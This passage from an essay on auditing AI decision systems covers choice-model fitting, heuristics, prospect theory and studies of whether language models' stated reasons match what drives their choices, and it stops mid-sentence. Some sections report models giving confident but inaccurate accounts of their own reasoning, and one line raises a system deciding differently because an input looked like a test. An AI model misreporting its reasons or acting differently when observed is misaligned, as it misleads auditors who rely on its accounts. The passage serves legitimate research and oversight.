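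She also needs a fair number of repeats, because small samples make a system look more consistent than it is. Suppose a system picks A or B with equal probability. In three repeats, the more frequent choice must occur at least twice, and it accounts for 75% of the picks on average. With 20 repeats the average is still 59%, although the true ceiling is 50%. One remedy is to find the more frequent choice in half of the repeats and count how often it occurs in the other half.

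With human participants the ceiling is usually unknown, because people who are asked the same question repeatedly remember it and get bored. Wilson and Collins therefore see limited value in using the average probability a model gives to each choice as an absolute measure of fit. As a substitute for the ceiling, Rmus and colleagues compared their fitted models with Centaur, a large model trained to predict human behaviour across many kinds of task. On choices between products, the fitted model and Centaur did about equally well. But in a learning task, the small fitted model's average log-likelihood was −26.2 and Centaur's was −53.6, so Centaur was well below the ceiling there. An auditor of a language model can instead measure the ceiling directly by paying for more runs.

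### Trying the method on simulated choices

Before trusting any of these results, the auditor should test her method on simulated data, where she knows the right answer. To test parameter recovery, she simulates choices from a known rule, runs her analysis on them and checks that the fitted parameters are close to the ones she used. To test model recovery, she simulates choices from each candidate rule in turn and records how often her method selects each of the other rules instead.

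*Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (2026) simulated 100 agents for each of its models, with parameters drawn from the range estimated for real subjects, and then fitted all the models to all the simulated data.

In the running example, the auditor can do most of the model recovery by hand. The weighted additive rule disagrees with take-the-best only on type 1 and with tallying only on type 2. A system that follows the weighted additive rule will therefore look like it follows one of the others only if it errs on at least half of the choices of one of those types. With an error rate of 13% and 20 choices per type, this happens less than once in 5,000 attempts. Five choices per type would still be enough to identify the correct rule about 96% of the time. With an error rate of 40% and 20 choices per type, however, the correct rule predicts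 more choices than both rivals only 57% of the time, so the auditor needs a larger sample.

Jagadish and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested their automated system on simulated decision-makers. When they replaced half of the choices with coin flips, the rules the system proposed predicted the true choice rates with a mean squared error of 0.011. The error rose to 0.029 when they replaced three quarters.

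Model recovery also shows how much to trust a winning model. Wilson and Collins simulated five models of people learning which slot machine pays best. When choices were noisy, the most complex model won on only 30% of the datasets it had generated, but when it won, it was the true source 97% of the time. The random-responding model always won on its own data, but it was the true source of only 54% of the datasets it won. This is probably because the BIC penalty makes simpler models win on noisy data generated by complex ones. A simple rule's win on noisy data is therefore weaker evidence for that rule than it appears.

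Parameter recovery can also fail when there is too little noise. Wilson and Collins note that very high values of β all produce nearly the same behaviour, so no analysis can tell them apart. This matters for language models because some of them give the same answer nearly every time. If a weighted sum perfectly separates a system's A choices from its B choices, scaling up the weights always improves the fit of a logistic regression, so the estimates grow without limit. The auditor then knows which option the system prefers on each item, but not how strongly. She can add items on which the system is close to indifferent, or use the probabilities of the two options if the system reports them.

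### When different rules fit equally well

Like Hoffman's two formulas, take-the-best and the weighted additive rule with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give identical answers on yes/no cues. The first cue outweighs the other three together (8 against 7), the second outweighs the last two (4 against 3), and the third outweighs the fourth, so later cues can't overturn the first one that favours an applicant. Gigerenzer and Brighton give the general condition, which is that the cues have the same order in both rules and no weight is smaller than the sum of those after it. (If a weight equals that sum, the additive rule can tie.) Weights of 100, 10, 3 and 1 would also give the same answers, so in this case we can infer almost nothing about the size of the weights from the choices.

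With these weights, the additive rule always favours the same option as take-the-best, but the two rules can predict different choice rates. Suppose A is better on all four cues in one pair, but better on only the first cue in another. Take-the-best decides both pairs on the first cue, so with a constant error rate it predicts A equally often in each. The weighted sums differ by 15 in the first pair and by 1 in the second, so with a logistic choice function and β = 0.5, the additive rule predicts A 99.9% and 62% of the time, respectively. An auditor who can repeat each prompt a hundred times could easily detect this difference.

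Different rules can also be hard to tell apart by how accurately they predict. In the 1970s, Dawes and others found that equal or even random weights could predict outcomes almost as accurately as multiple regression weights, and sometimes more accurately.

The four-cue example shows why it isn't. On 29 of the 40 patterns of advantage, neither tallying nor the weighted additive rule with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 ends in a tie. The two rules choose differently on only one of those 29, type 2. If the cues vary independently and each applicant has an even chance of having each attribute, the two sums also have a correlation of 0.91. Both rules give every cue a positive weight, so any applicant with many good attributes does well under both. Dawes was predicting outcomes rather than judges' decisions, but the arithmetic is the same. High accuracy on ordinary cases shows that the auditor has the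 right cues with the right signs, but it is much weaker evidence about the weights.

The measure of fit can also mislead, because a rule's predictions can correlate highly with actual choice rates even if most of them are close to 0.5. Jagadish and colleagues compared two rules for human choices between products with graded ratings. The correlations were about equal, at 0.80 and 0.77, but 54% of the first rule's predictions lay between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 20% of the second's. Jagadish and colleagues therefore preferred the second rule.

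A good fit is weak evidence for a rule if rival rules fit too, as the type 3 items showed, but psychologists have often neglected this. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a 2000 estimate by Roberts and Pashler that thousands of psychology articles had relied on a good fit as their only evidence for a model.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar argument about language models that predict human decisions. A pattern of risky choices might fit risk aversion, loss aversion, selective attention, a heuristic or some mixture of them. Accurate prediction is evidence that a model can predict decisions, but Wang wants anyone who claims to explain them to specify what they are explaining and to rule out weaker accounts that would pass the same test. The argument applies equally when a short rule predicts a language model's decisions. But an auditor who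 only wants to forecast decisions doesn't need to explain them, so she can use either of two rules that make the same predictions on every case the bank will ever see.

### Do simple rules keep their advantage with more data?

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that simple rules often predict better because they ignore information. They divide a method's expected prediction error into three parts:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

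Bias is the error that remains after averaging a method's predictions over many samples. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. A flexible method can have low bias but high variance, because it fits the random noise in each sample.

Their illustration uses London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to samples of 30 observations. Higher degrees fitted the sample better, but degree 4 predicted new observations better than any lower or higher degree. They also report that, across 20 real datasets, multiple regression fitted the known data better than tallying or take-the-best but predicted new cases less accurately than either. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, and the other two used 7.7.

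Those results concern predictions about the world, such as which school has more dropouts, but the same trade-off applies to the auditor when she predicts a system's decisions. Suppose a system scores applicants on four independent yes/no cues worth 8, 6, 4 and 2 points, and each applicant has an even chance of having each one. Its scores also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The auditor could estimate four weights by regression, or assume equal weights and estimate one number. Assuming equal weights adds 5 to her mean squared error, however many cases she has, because the true weights differ. Regression avoids this bias, but estimating four weights adds about four times as much variance to her predictions as estimating one.

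With 30 scored applications, equal weights add roughly 8.5 to the unavoidable error of 100, and regression adds 13.3. The two methods are level at about 60 applications. With 1,000, equal weights still add 5.1 and regression adds only 0.4. So for a rule with a handful of cues, simple weighting has only a small advantage in small samples, and an auditor of a language model can collect enough cases in minutes to eliminate it. If take-the-best or tallying still predicts better with thousands of varied cases, the system's choices probably follow something close to that rule.

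If the system reacts consistently to wording that nobody coded as a variable, repeating the same prompts won't average out those reactions, so the auditor needs new cases. She can produce as many as she likes if she writes the applications herself. If she has to rely on the bank's files, she may find only 40 applicants with, say, a recent bankruptcy and a high income, so her sample for that group will be small. Her sample will also be small after the company updates its system, until she has collected new decisions.

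The number of parameters can also grow faster than the sample. Twenty yes/no cues have 190 pairs that might interact and more than a million possible combinations of values. A method that tries to learn all of these will have high variance even with many thousands of choices. The sensible competitor to a heuristic is therefore a weighted sum with a few interactions that the auditor has reason to expect. She can choose between the two by how well they predict the held-out cases.

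## Attribute weights in language-model choices and the reasons the models give

The auditor could also ask the system for its reasons, which is quicker than inferring its rule from its choices and might reveal cues she never thought to code. But people's accounts of their own judgments are only partly right, as Hoffman found when he asked judges to divide 100 points among nine scores. Freedman and Toni ran a similar check on language models by fitting a weighted sum to the models' choices and comparing it with the reasons the models gave.

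### How well a weighted sum predicts the choices

In the study, models chose between two drugs, between policies for a community, and between software options for a small engineering team. The options in all three themes had four attributes with three levels each. The study tested four fairly small models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each in two settings, one with little or no reasoning before the answer and one with more.

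For each theme and setting, Freedman and Toni fitted a separate logistic regression to the 4,800 choices on the 400 training problems:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is A's level minus B's on one attribute. Low counts as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1, so d runs from −2 to 2. Each β is the attribute's weight, and β₀ absorbs any general tendency to pick option A. A weight times its difference is the attribute's contribution to the choice. Here is an example with invented weights and no constant:

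| Attribute | Weight | A's level minus B's | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | +2 | +2.4 |
| Safety | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Durability | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Adherence | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |

The contributions add up to 1.7, so the rule gives drug A an 85% probability of being chosen. Efficacy contributes most, which makes it what Freedman and Toni call the driver of the choice.

On the 100 test problems, the fitted rules matched 80.4% of the models' choices. A rule with equal weights matched 69.2%, and tallying, which ignores the size of each difference, matched 63.4%. Equal weights do much better on ordinary cases, but every test problem involved a trade-off, so the weights mattered. Tallying also lost accuracy when each option was better on the same number of attributes, because its prediction is then a guess. If the researchers sampled the levels evenly, this happened in 36%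 of the problems.

The rule's 80.4% accuracy is probably close to the maximum possible. When Freedman and Toni compared answers to the same problem across layouts and runs, two answers agreed 73.3% of the time. With that much inconsistency, a rule that gives one answer per problem can't match more than about 84% of choices. Freedman and Toni also tried a more flexible model that looked up each combination of differences in a table, but its accuracy was only 80.6%. This small improvement is only limited evidence that the attributes don't interact, because the table had fewer than two training problems per possible combination, and the method used an additive rule to fill the gaps.

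The fitted rule's accuracy varied widely around the average. It matched 89.0% of GPT-5-mini's choices between policies in the setting with more reasoning. For Ministral, it matched only about 65% of the reasoning version's choices on all three themes, compared with 76% to 79% for the version without reasoning. In a further test, two models chose between hospital cybersecurity plans with six attributes, and the rule matched 84.7% and 89.0% of their choices.

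### How often the stated reason matches

The models had to name the most important attribute immediately after their choice, on the same line. They named the attribute that drove their choices according to the fitted rule 61.0% of the time. A model's choices could be predictable even when the reason it gave was inaccurate. The rule for GPT-5-nano without reasoning matched 86.5% of its software choices, but the model named the driving attribute in only 36.8% of cases.

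The 61% match rate understates how accurate the reasons are. Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that most favours the option the rule predicts. When the rule predicts the wrong option, a model explaining its actual choice is unlikely to name that attribute. This affects up to 19.6% of the choices. When the rule predicted the right option, the match rate was probably closer to 76% (61.0 divided by 80.4).

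However, a stated reason can easily match the driver by luck. If the researchers sampled the levels evenly, the chosen option was better on only one attribute in roughly four cases out of ten, and in those cases any reason that favoured the choice would match the driver. Under the same assumption, a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would match about 70% of the time. The models weren't picking at random, since they named the irrelevant packaging or label border in at most 0.3% of cases. But their 76% match rate is only slightly above 70%, so it is weak evidence that they know their own weights.

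Freedman and Toni tested whether mismatches were more common when two attributes contributed almost equally. They measured the margin, which is the gap between the largest and second-largest contributions to the option the model chose. In the drug example it is 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9. The stated reason differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest margins and in 11.0% of cases in the quarter with the largest. Many mismatches are therefore cases in which two attributes contributed about equally and naming either would be reasonable. Part of this decline is automatic, because when only one attribute favours the choice, the second-largest contribution is zero or negative, which makes the margin wide and a match almost certain. The mismatches in the largest-margin quarter are harder to justify, because the models named something other than an attribute with a clear lead.

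Freedman and Toni also had the models score, in a fresh conversation, how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1. This did not help, as the top-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time. In three of the eight settings, the models usually gave a positive score even to attributes on which the two options were equal. The scores seem to reflect how important an attribute is in general rather than how much it mattered in the case at hand, and the same may be true of some of the named reasons.

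A low match can also come from the measurement. Chen and colleagues compared the priorities that 1,396 people stated for AI answers with their ratings of 29,347 answers. People who said they valued an attribute gave higher ratings to models that other people perceived as strong on it, but not to answers that scored well on a text measure of the same attribute. The participants may have known what they liked, while the text measures captured something else. This explanation mostly doesn't apply to Freedman and Toni's models, which read each attribute's name and level in the prompt.

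### Removing the driver

Changing an attribute and checking whether the choice changes is a better test than comparing labels. Freedman and Toni did this in three of their settings, all with little or no reasoning. They changed one attribute at a time, either deleting it from both options or setting it to medium for both. In the drug example, deleting efficacy leaves a sum of −0.7, so the rule predicts drug B 67% of the time. If the model had named durability as its reason, deleting durability would leave a sum of 1.2, and the rule would still predict drug A 77% of the time.

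In 314 cases, about a quarter of the total, the attribute the model gave as its reason differed from the one the fitted rule identified as driving its choice. Deleting the attribute identified by the rule changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while deleting the stated attribute changed it in 36.0%. Setting each attribute to medium instead changed the choice in 59.6% and 30.6% of cases, respectively. The second method is cleaner because a model may treat a missing safety rating as a bad sign.

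For me this would be hard to explain away if the models knew their reasons better than the regression did.

The gap between the rates is more informative than the rates themselves, because a model sometimes changes its answer even when the problem stays the same, which adds some noise to both. Where removing the driver left the choice unchanged, the other attributes may have been enough to support it.

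The removal test also can't show that the models add up weighted attributes. If a model used take-the-best, removing the attribute that decided the case would change many choices too. Freedman and Toni compared their fitted rule with equal weights and with tallying, but not with take-the-best. Their choice problems could distinguish take-the-best from a weighted sum. For Qwen3-14B's policy choices, effectiveness has 40% of the total weight, compliance 22%, safety 22% and ease of implementation 16%. A policy that is one level better on effectiveness but one level worse on both compliance and safety therefore loses under the weighted sum and wins under take-the-best. Freedman and Toni have published their data, so this comparison would take little work.

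### A test with known weights

In these experiments nobody knows the true weights, so a mismatch between the reported and fitted weights can come from a wrong report or a wrong fit. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training known weights into two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models on 50 choices per shopper, in which the shopper always took the option with the higher weighted sum. The models could not guess the weights from common sense, and the weights never appeared in the training text.

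Plunkett and colleagues then collected 50 new choices per shopper and estimated the models' attribute weights by logistic regression. The estimates correlated 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights the researchers had chosen, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models couldn't infer the answer from their earlier choices, because those weren't in the conversation.

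The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights in the models' choices.

| Weights and reports compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained-in weights, reports from the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
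| Native weights, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models in the first row are the control. They were not trained on the shoppers' choices and could not predict the weights, so the trained models must have learned something about the weights that they could report. The correlation of 0.54 is still moderate, since the reports account for only 29% of the variance in the weights. The correlation may understate the models' accuracy, because a regression on 50 choices gives fairly noisy estimates of the five weights.

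For the practice, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. They also found that practice helped with native weights, the ones the models already used for shoppers they had never trained on. This result matters most to an auditor, because a bank's system has no trained-in weights to look up.

This result is also the most open to other explanations. A model can use a general idea of what Jean Valjean would like both to choose a cereal for him and to answer the question about weights, without any access to how it made the choice. The models may also have learned from practice how to use the scale, on which a negative number means that less is better. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. For comparison, they put the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights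 at about 0.80.

### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models and tracked both abilities during training. Qwen3-32B learned to apply the intended weights long before it could accurately report the weights it was using. After 1,000 training steps, the weights in its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights in its choices. By step 3,000 these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report its weights.

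Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about equally well, but their reports of the new weights did not become accurate. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain. Among the Gemma 4 models they tested, only the one with 31 billion parameters combined good choices with accurate reports, and both improved together in that model. An auditor therefore has to compare a system's reported weights with the fitted ones, because consistent choices don't show that the reports are accurate.

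Reasoning before answering may help models report more accurately. In a single training run by Atkinson and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was allowed to reason before answering, and its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early drop in accuracy.

The researchers also asked whether accurate reports come from the same internal process as the choices. A model could give the right weights for unrelated reasons, and they call a report "introspection" only if it is both accurate and caused by the process it describes. To study this, they trained 32 pairs of small add-ons to the model. Both add-ons in a pair learned the same shopper's preferences and chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each add-on, the researchers estimated how much each of its parts contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged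 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of the network's 64. In the others, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

This is decent evidence that accurate reports can share a cause with the choices, at least for simple preferences that researchers have trained into the models. But the similarity score can't yet reliably show whether a particular model's reports are accurate, because the two groups' scores overlap. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 shoppers within a single model, the score correlated only 0.20 with the accuracy of the reports.

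### Do stated reasons help predict new answers?

Most explanations are prose and contain no weights to check, but researchers can still test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the system will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, someone uses an explanation to predict the system's answer to a case. In counterfactual simulation, they see one case with the system's answer and explanation, then predict its answer to a changed version of the case. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it improves predictions about changed cases.

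The strongest positive evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They turned seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, into questions with two possible answers. For each question they found a similar one that differed in at most two features. A second language model, the predictor, saw the first question and the system's answer, and guessed its answer to the similar question, once with the system's explanation and once without. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

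normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 systems, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain, which is the share of the gap to 100% accuracy that explanations closed, ranged from 11% to 36.5%. For example, a rise from 70% to 79% is a normalized gain of 9/30, or 30%. The average normalized gain was highest for diabetes diagnosis (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

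To test whether the systems' explanations reflect self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The systems' own explanations were better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain, and the substitutes delivered about nine tenths of the benefit. An explanation therefore seems to help mainly because it spells out a sensible way to judge the case, which another capable model can also do. The small remaining advantage is consistent with self-knowledge, but for systems that reason before answering, it could also come from access to their own reasoning.

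Depending on the system, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. A rule fitted to many such dilemmas could have picked up a weight on the victims' sex, which the stated principle does not reveal.

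Explanations seem to help people predict a model's answers less than they help other language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had both predict a model's answers to variations of yes/no questions. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The 28 human participants, who predicted GPT-4's answers, improved only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. This is worrying for human oversight, because an auditor who reads explanations may become more confident in her predictions without making better ones.

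*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models used as predictors can do well by solving the task themselves and largely ignoring the explanation. The original classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have matched it 50% of the time. Predictors that saw only the task description and the category names matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, which means that they shared many of its mistakes. Explanations improved their predictions only slightly. When the researchers replaced the category names with neutral labels, the best explanation was one that revealed which label stood for which category.

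These experiments used predictors with at most 15 billion parameters. The shortcut also can't account for the gains Mayne and colleagues found, because they subtracted the predictors' accuracy without an explanation. If anything, a predictor that ignores explanations makes the explanations look less useful than they are.

The more serious challenge comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which searched real user conversations for unexpected behaviour and then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a short piece of code and, in 26 of 30 runs, gave the wrong range for the random numbers the code produces. Renaming the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30 runs. The original names had apparently suggested the wrong range.

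Karvonen and colleagues used cases like this to train systems to explain their own behaviour. When other models had to predict which edits would matter in new cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

The two findings are probably compatible. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary cases, in which a system mostly decides as a sensible judge would, so a sensible-sounding explanation is a good guide. Karvonen and colleagues selected cases in which the system did something odd, where such an explanation is likely to miss the cause. If so, explanations are least reliable for odd decisions, which are the ones an auditor most needs to understand.

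Training improved a narrower kind of self-report. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both became much better at this, even on types of prompt absent from their training, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the same transcripts from outside. But when the researchers trained one small model on data about another, it predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. They found no sign that a model has special access to its own reasons.

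An auditor who can query the system doesn't have to trust either kind of report. If the system gives an unstable job as its reason for rejecting an applicant, she can edit the job history, run the application again 30 times and count the approvals. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at one to two dollars. She can't check every reason this way. For example, no simple edit would show whether the system had decided differently because the input looked like a test.

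## Fitted models of risk taking, learning and tact

The rules fitted so far mostly weigh the attributes of an option. Psychologists have also modelled how people take risks, learn from feedback and break bad news, and researchers now fit these models to the choices of language models. The parameters have names such as "loss aversion" and "social utility". Fitting gives each parameter a value even if the choices contain no information about it, so these values require more careful interpretation than the cue weights did.

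### Prospect theory by hand

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between options with uncertain payoffs. Its value function turns an amount of money x into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ · (−x)^σ for losses

Its weighting function turns a probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

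When σ is below 1, each additional dollar counts for less, so the chooser is cautious about gains. The parameter λ measures loss aversion, so at λ = 2, losing $10 counts twice as much as winning $10. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. If all three parameters equal 1, the theory reduces to expected value, the average payoff over many plays.

An 80% chance of $5,000 has a higher expected value, $4,000, than a certain $3,500. In 2010 the economists Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen estimated σ = 0.67, λ = 2.63 and γ = 0.685 for people in Vietnam. With those estimates, $5,000 is worth 5,000^0.67 = 301 and the 80% chance has a weight of 0.67, so the gamble is worth 200. The certain $3,500 is worth 3,500^0.67 = 237, so the theory predicts the safe choice. If both amounts are losses, the theory multiplies both values by −λ, or −2.63, which reverses their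 order, so it predicts the gamble.

To get from values to probabilities, researchers use the same logistic choice function as for a weighted sum, with its consistency parameter β.

### Reasoning systems and expected value

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave this gamble and two others to 20 language models and 360 people. One of the others is almost a tie (a 33% chance of $100 against a 34% chance of $96), and the third has small stakes (a 10% chance of $7 against a 20% chance of $4). Each gamble appeared as a gain and as a loss, and the models received its options in both orders. The models had to give a choice alone, a choice with one sentence of explanation, or a choice with a brief mathematical explanation. In another condition, the prompt listed 20 or 100 past payoffs of each option instead of the probabilities. Each model answered the resulting 324 questions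 ten times.

The systems fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning systems (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro) correlated between 0.86 and 1 with those of a chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value. For conversational systems such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Neither group chose much like people, and the highest correlation between a leading reasoning system and the human choices was 0.42.

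Comparisons within families of open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference between the conversational and reasoning systems. For example, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational systems, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning systems.

The conversational systems' choices also changed with the order of the options, the framing as gain or loss, and whether the systems were asked for an explanation, none of which should matter. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most of these systems closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. Lists of past payoffs made people more like the expected-value chooser but made all the leading systems less like it, the conversational ones by far the most.

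An auditor hardly needs prospect theory to predict how one of these reasoning systems will choose between gambles with stated odds, because expected value does nearly as well with no parameters to fit. Prospect theory doesn't capture everything that affects the conversational systems' choices. For these gambles, predictions from the version that Ge and colleagues prefer had correlations of 0.55 to 0.87 with the conversational systems' choice rates, compared with at least 0.96 for the reasoning systems. The theory has no term for the order of the options, so it can't reproduce an order effect.

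### Parameters that the choices cannot fix

The estimates for the reasoning systems look strange, even though the theory predicts their choices almost perfectly. The table shows estimates from the standard version of the theory, fitted to the gambles with stated odds. The search allowed values from 0.01 to 1,000.

| Chooser | σ | λ (loss aversion) | γ | β (consistency) | Correlation with actual choice rates |
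|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.33 | 1,000 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 | 1,000 | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.30 | 150 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.04 | 66 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

Taken literally, the fitted values mean that DeepSeek-R1 weights losses 1,000 times as heavily as gains, and Gemini-2.5-Pro weights them about half as heavily. But the two systems make very similar choices.

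The gambles explain part of this. Each one involves only gains or only losses, so no choice required weighing a possible gain against a possible loss. In a gamble over losses, λ multiplies every value, so the predicted choice depends only on the product of β and λ. The gambles over gains could be used to estimate β, and therefore λ, but only if the system sometimes chose the worse option. The reasoning systems rarely did, so the fit can't estimate either parameter precisely.

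The other two parameters, σ and γ, are also poorly determined. Ge and colleagues also fitted a version that drops λ and has one β for gains and another for losses. For GPT-5.1 this gave σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, where the standard version had given 1.33 and 1.16. The new values describe a cautious chooser who overweights small probabilities, while the standard ones describe a risk-seeker who underweights them. Working through the formulas shows that both pairs favour the higher expected value in all three gambles, as does σ = γ = 1. If a system always takes the higher expected value, its choices therefore can't be used to tell these values apart.

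A different question would easily distinguish the two pairs. Under the first pair, GPT-5.1 should be indifferent between the 80% chance of $5,000 and a certain $3,520, while under the second the certain amount is $4,320. The auditor could offer $3,900 for certain and see which option the system takes. If she raises the certain amount in small steps until the system switches, she gets a usable estimate even from a system that always answers the same question the same way. A few such switching points at different probabilities would let her estimate σ and γ separately.

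The confidence intervals don't reveal these problems. For GPT-5.1 in the two-β version, the 95% interval for σ runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate of 0.87. For DeepSeek-R1, the interval for the gain β runs from 832 to 832. The fit was probably equally good in every direction, so the search stopped where it had started, and the zero width doesn't show that the estimate is precise.

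The human estimates are unstable too. For people, the fitted σ is 0.04 in the standard version, which indicates extreme caution, and 0.87 in the other version, which is close to neutral. The mean squared error is 0.004 in both. Ge and colleagues advise against reading the parameters as precise estimates and rely on the broad contrast between the two groups of systems. These problems do not undermine that contrast, because it is visible in the raw choices.

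### Systems that prospect theory does not describe

Better gambles help, but they don't guarantee a good fit. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave each system 35 pairs of lotteries, repeating each pair 256 times. Tanaka and her co-authors had designed the pairs to measure the three parameters. Seven of the pairs mix gains with losses, which is necessary for measuring loss aversion. In one of them, option K gives an even chance of winning or losing $4, and option U gives even chances of winning $30 or losing $21. If σ is 1, a chooser who prefers K must weigh losses more than 1.5 times as heavily as gains.

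Wang and colleagues set a minimum standard before interpreting any parameter. The predicted choice rates had to be within 20 percentage points of the actual ones on average, and the log-likelihood had to be at least 10% better than for guessing. Two of the seven systems, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, failed both tests. The predictions for Llama were off by 33 points on average. The loss-aversion estimates for three systems, including one that failed, were exactly 0.01 or 4.00, which look like the limits of the search range.

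Part of the failure may come from the fitting. The choice function in this study has no β, so the exponent σ has to describe both the attitude to risk and the consistency of the predicted choices. A lower σ shrinks the differences between options and makes mistakes more probable, so a system that followed expected value but made frequent mistakes could appear cautious. Among the systems that passed, σ was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and some of that apparent caution may be noise. The researchers also switched off reasoning or told the systems not to calculate expected values, so the results describe GPT-5-Mini, for example, only under that restriction.

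They then replaced the numerical probabilities with words. To find out what a phrase meant to a system, they offered it a choice between a "likely" win of $100 and a stated chance of the same win, and looked for the chance at which it chose each option half the time. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, "likely" was equivalent to 46% and "somewhat likely" to only 5%. When they rewrote the lotteries with phrases matched to each system's readings, the parameters shifted. When only the riskier option used words, λ rose from 0.57 to 2.26 for Mistral-7B and from 1.21 to 2.01 for Qwen2.5-32B.

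Some phrases were poor matches for the probabilities they replaced. In Qwen2.5-32B's lotteries, "somewhat likely" stood in for 10%, although that system had treated the phrase as 46%. The researchers rescaled the phrases so that the probabilities in each lottery added up to 100%, but the system may not have done the same. The shifts are good evidence that estimates from numerical lotteries don't carry over to verbal ones, but weaker evidence that the systems' attitude to losses changed.

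### Learning from feedback

In the tasks so far, the system already had the odds or could read them off a list. Psychologists use the Iowa Gambling Task to test how people learn odds from experience. The player draws repeatedly from four decks of cards. Decks A and B pay more per card, but their penalties are so large that they lose money in the long run. Decks C and D pay less per card but are better overall. C and D have the same expected payoff, but penalties are rarer in D.

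In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 80 rounds of this task to 120 people and five systems that are now old. The researchers turned the decks into treasure chests to make the task harder for the systems to recognise. All five systems chose the good decks more often than people did. In the last ten rounds, people picked C 32% of the time and D 29%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked D 88% of the time and o4-mini picked C 80%.

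The learning model that Li and colleagues fitted has prospect theory's value function, with an exponent they call α, and one equation for memory. After every round, the player's expectation E for each deck becomes:

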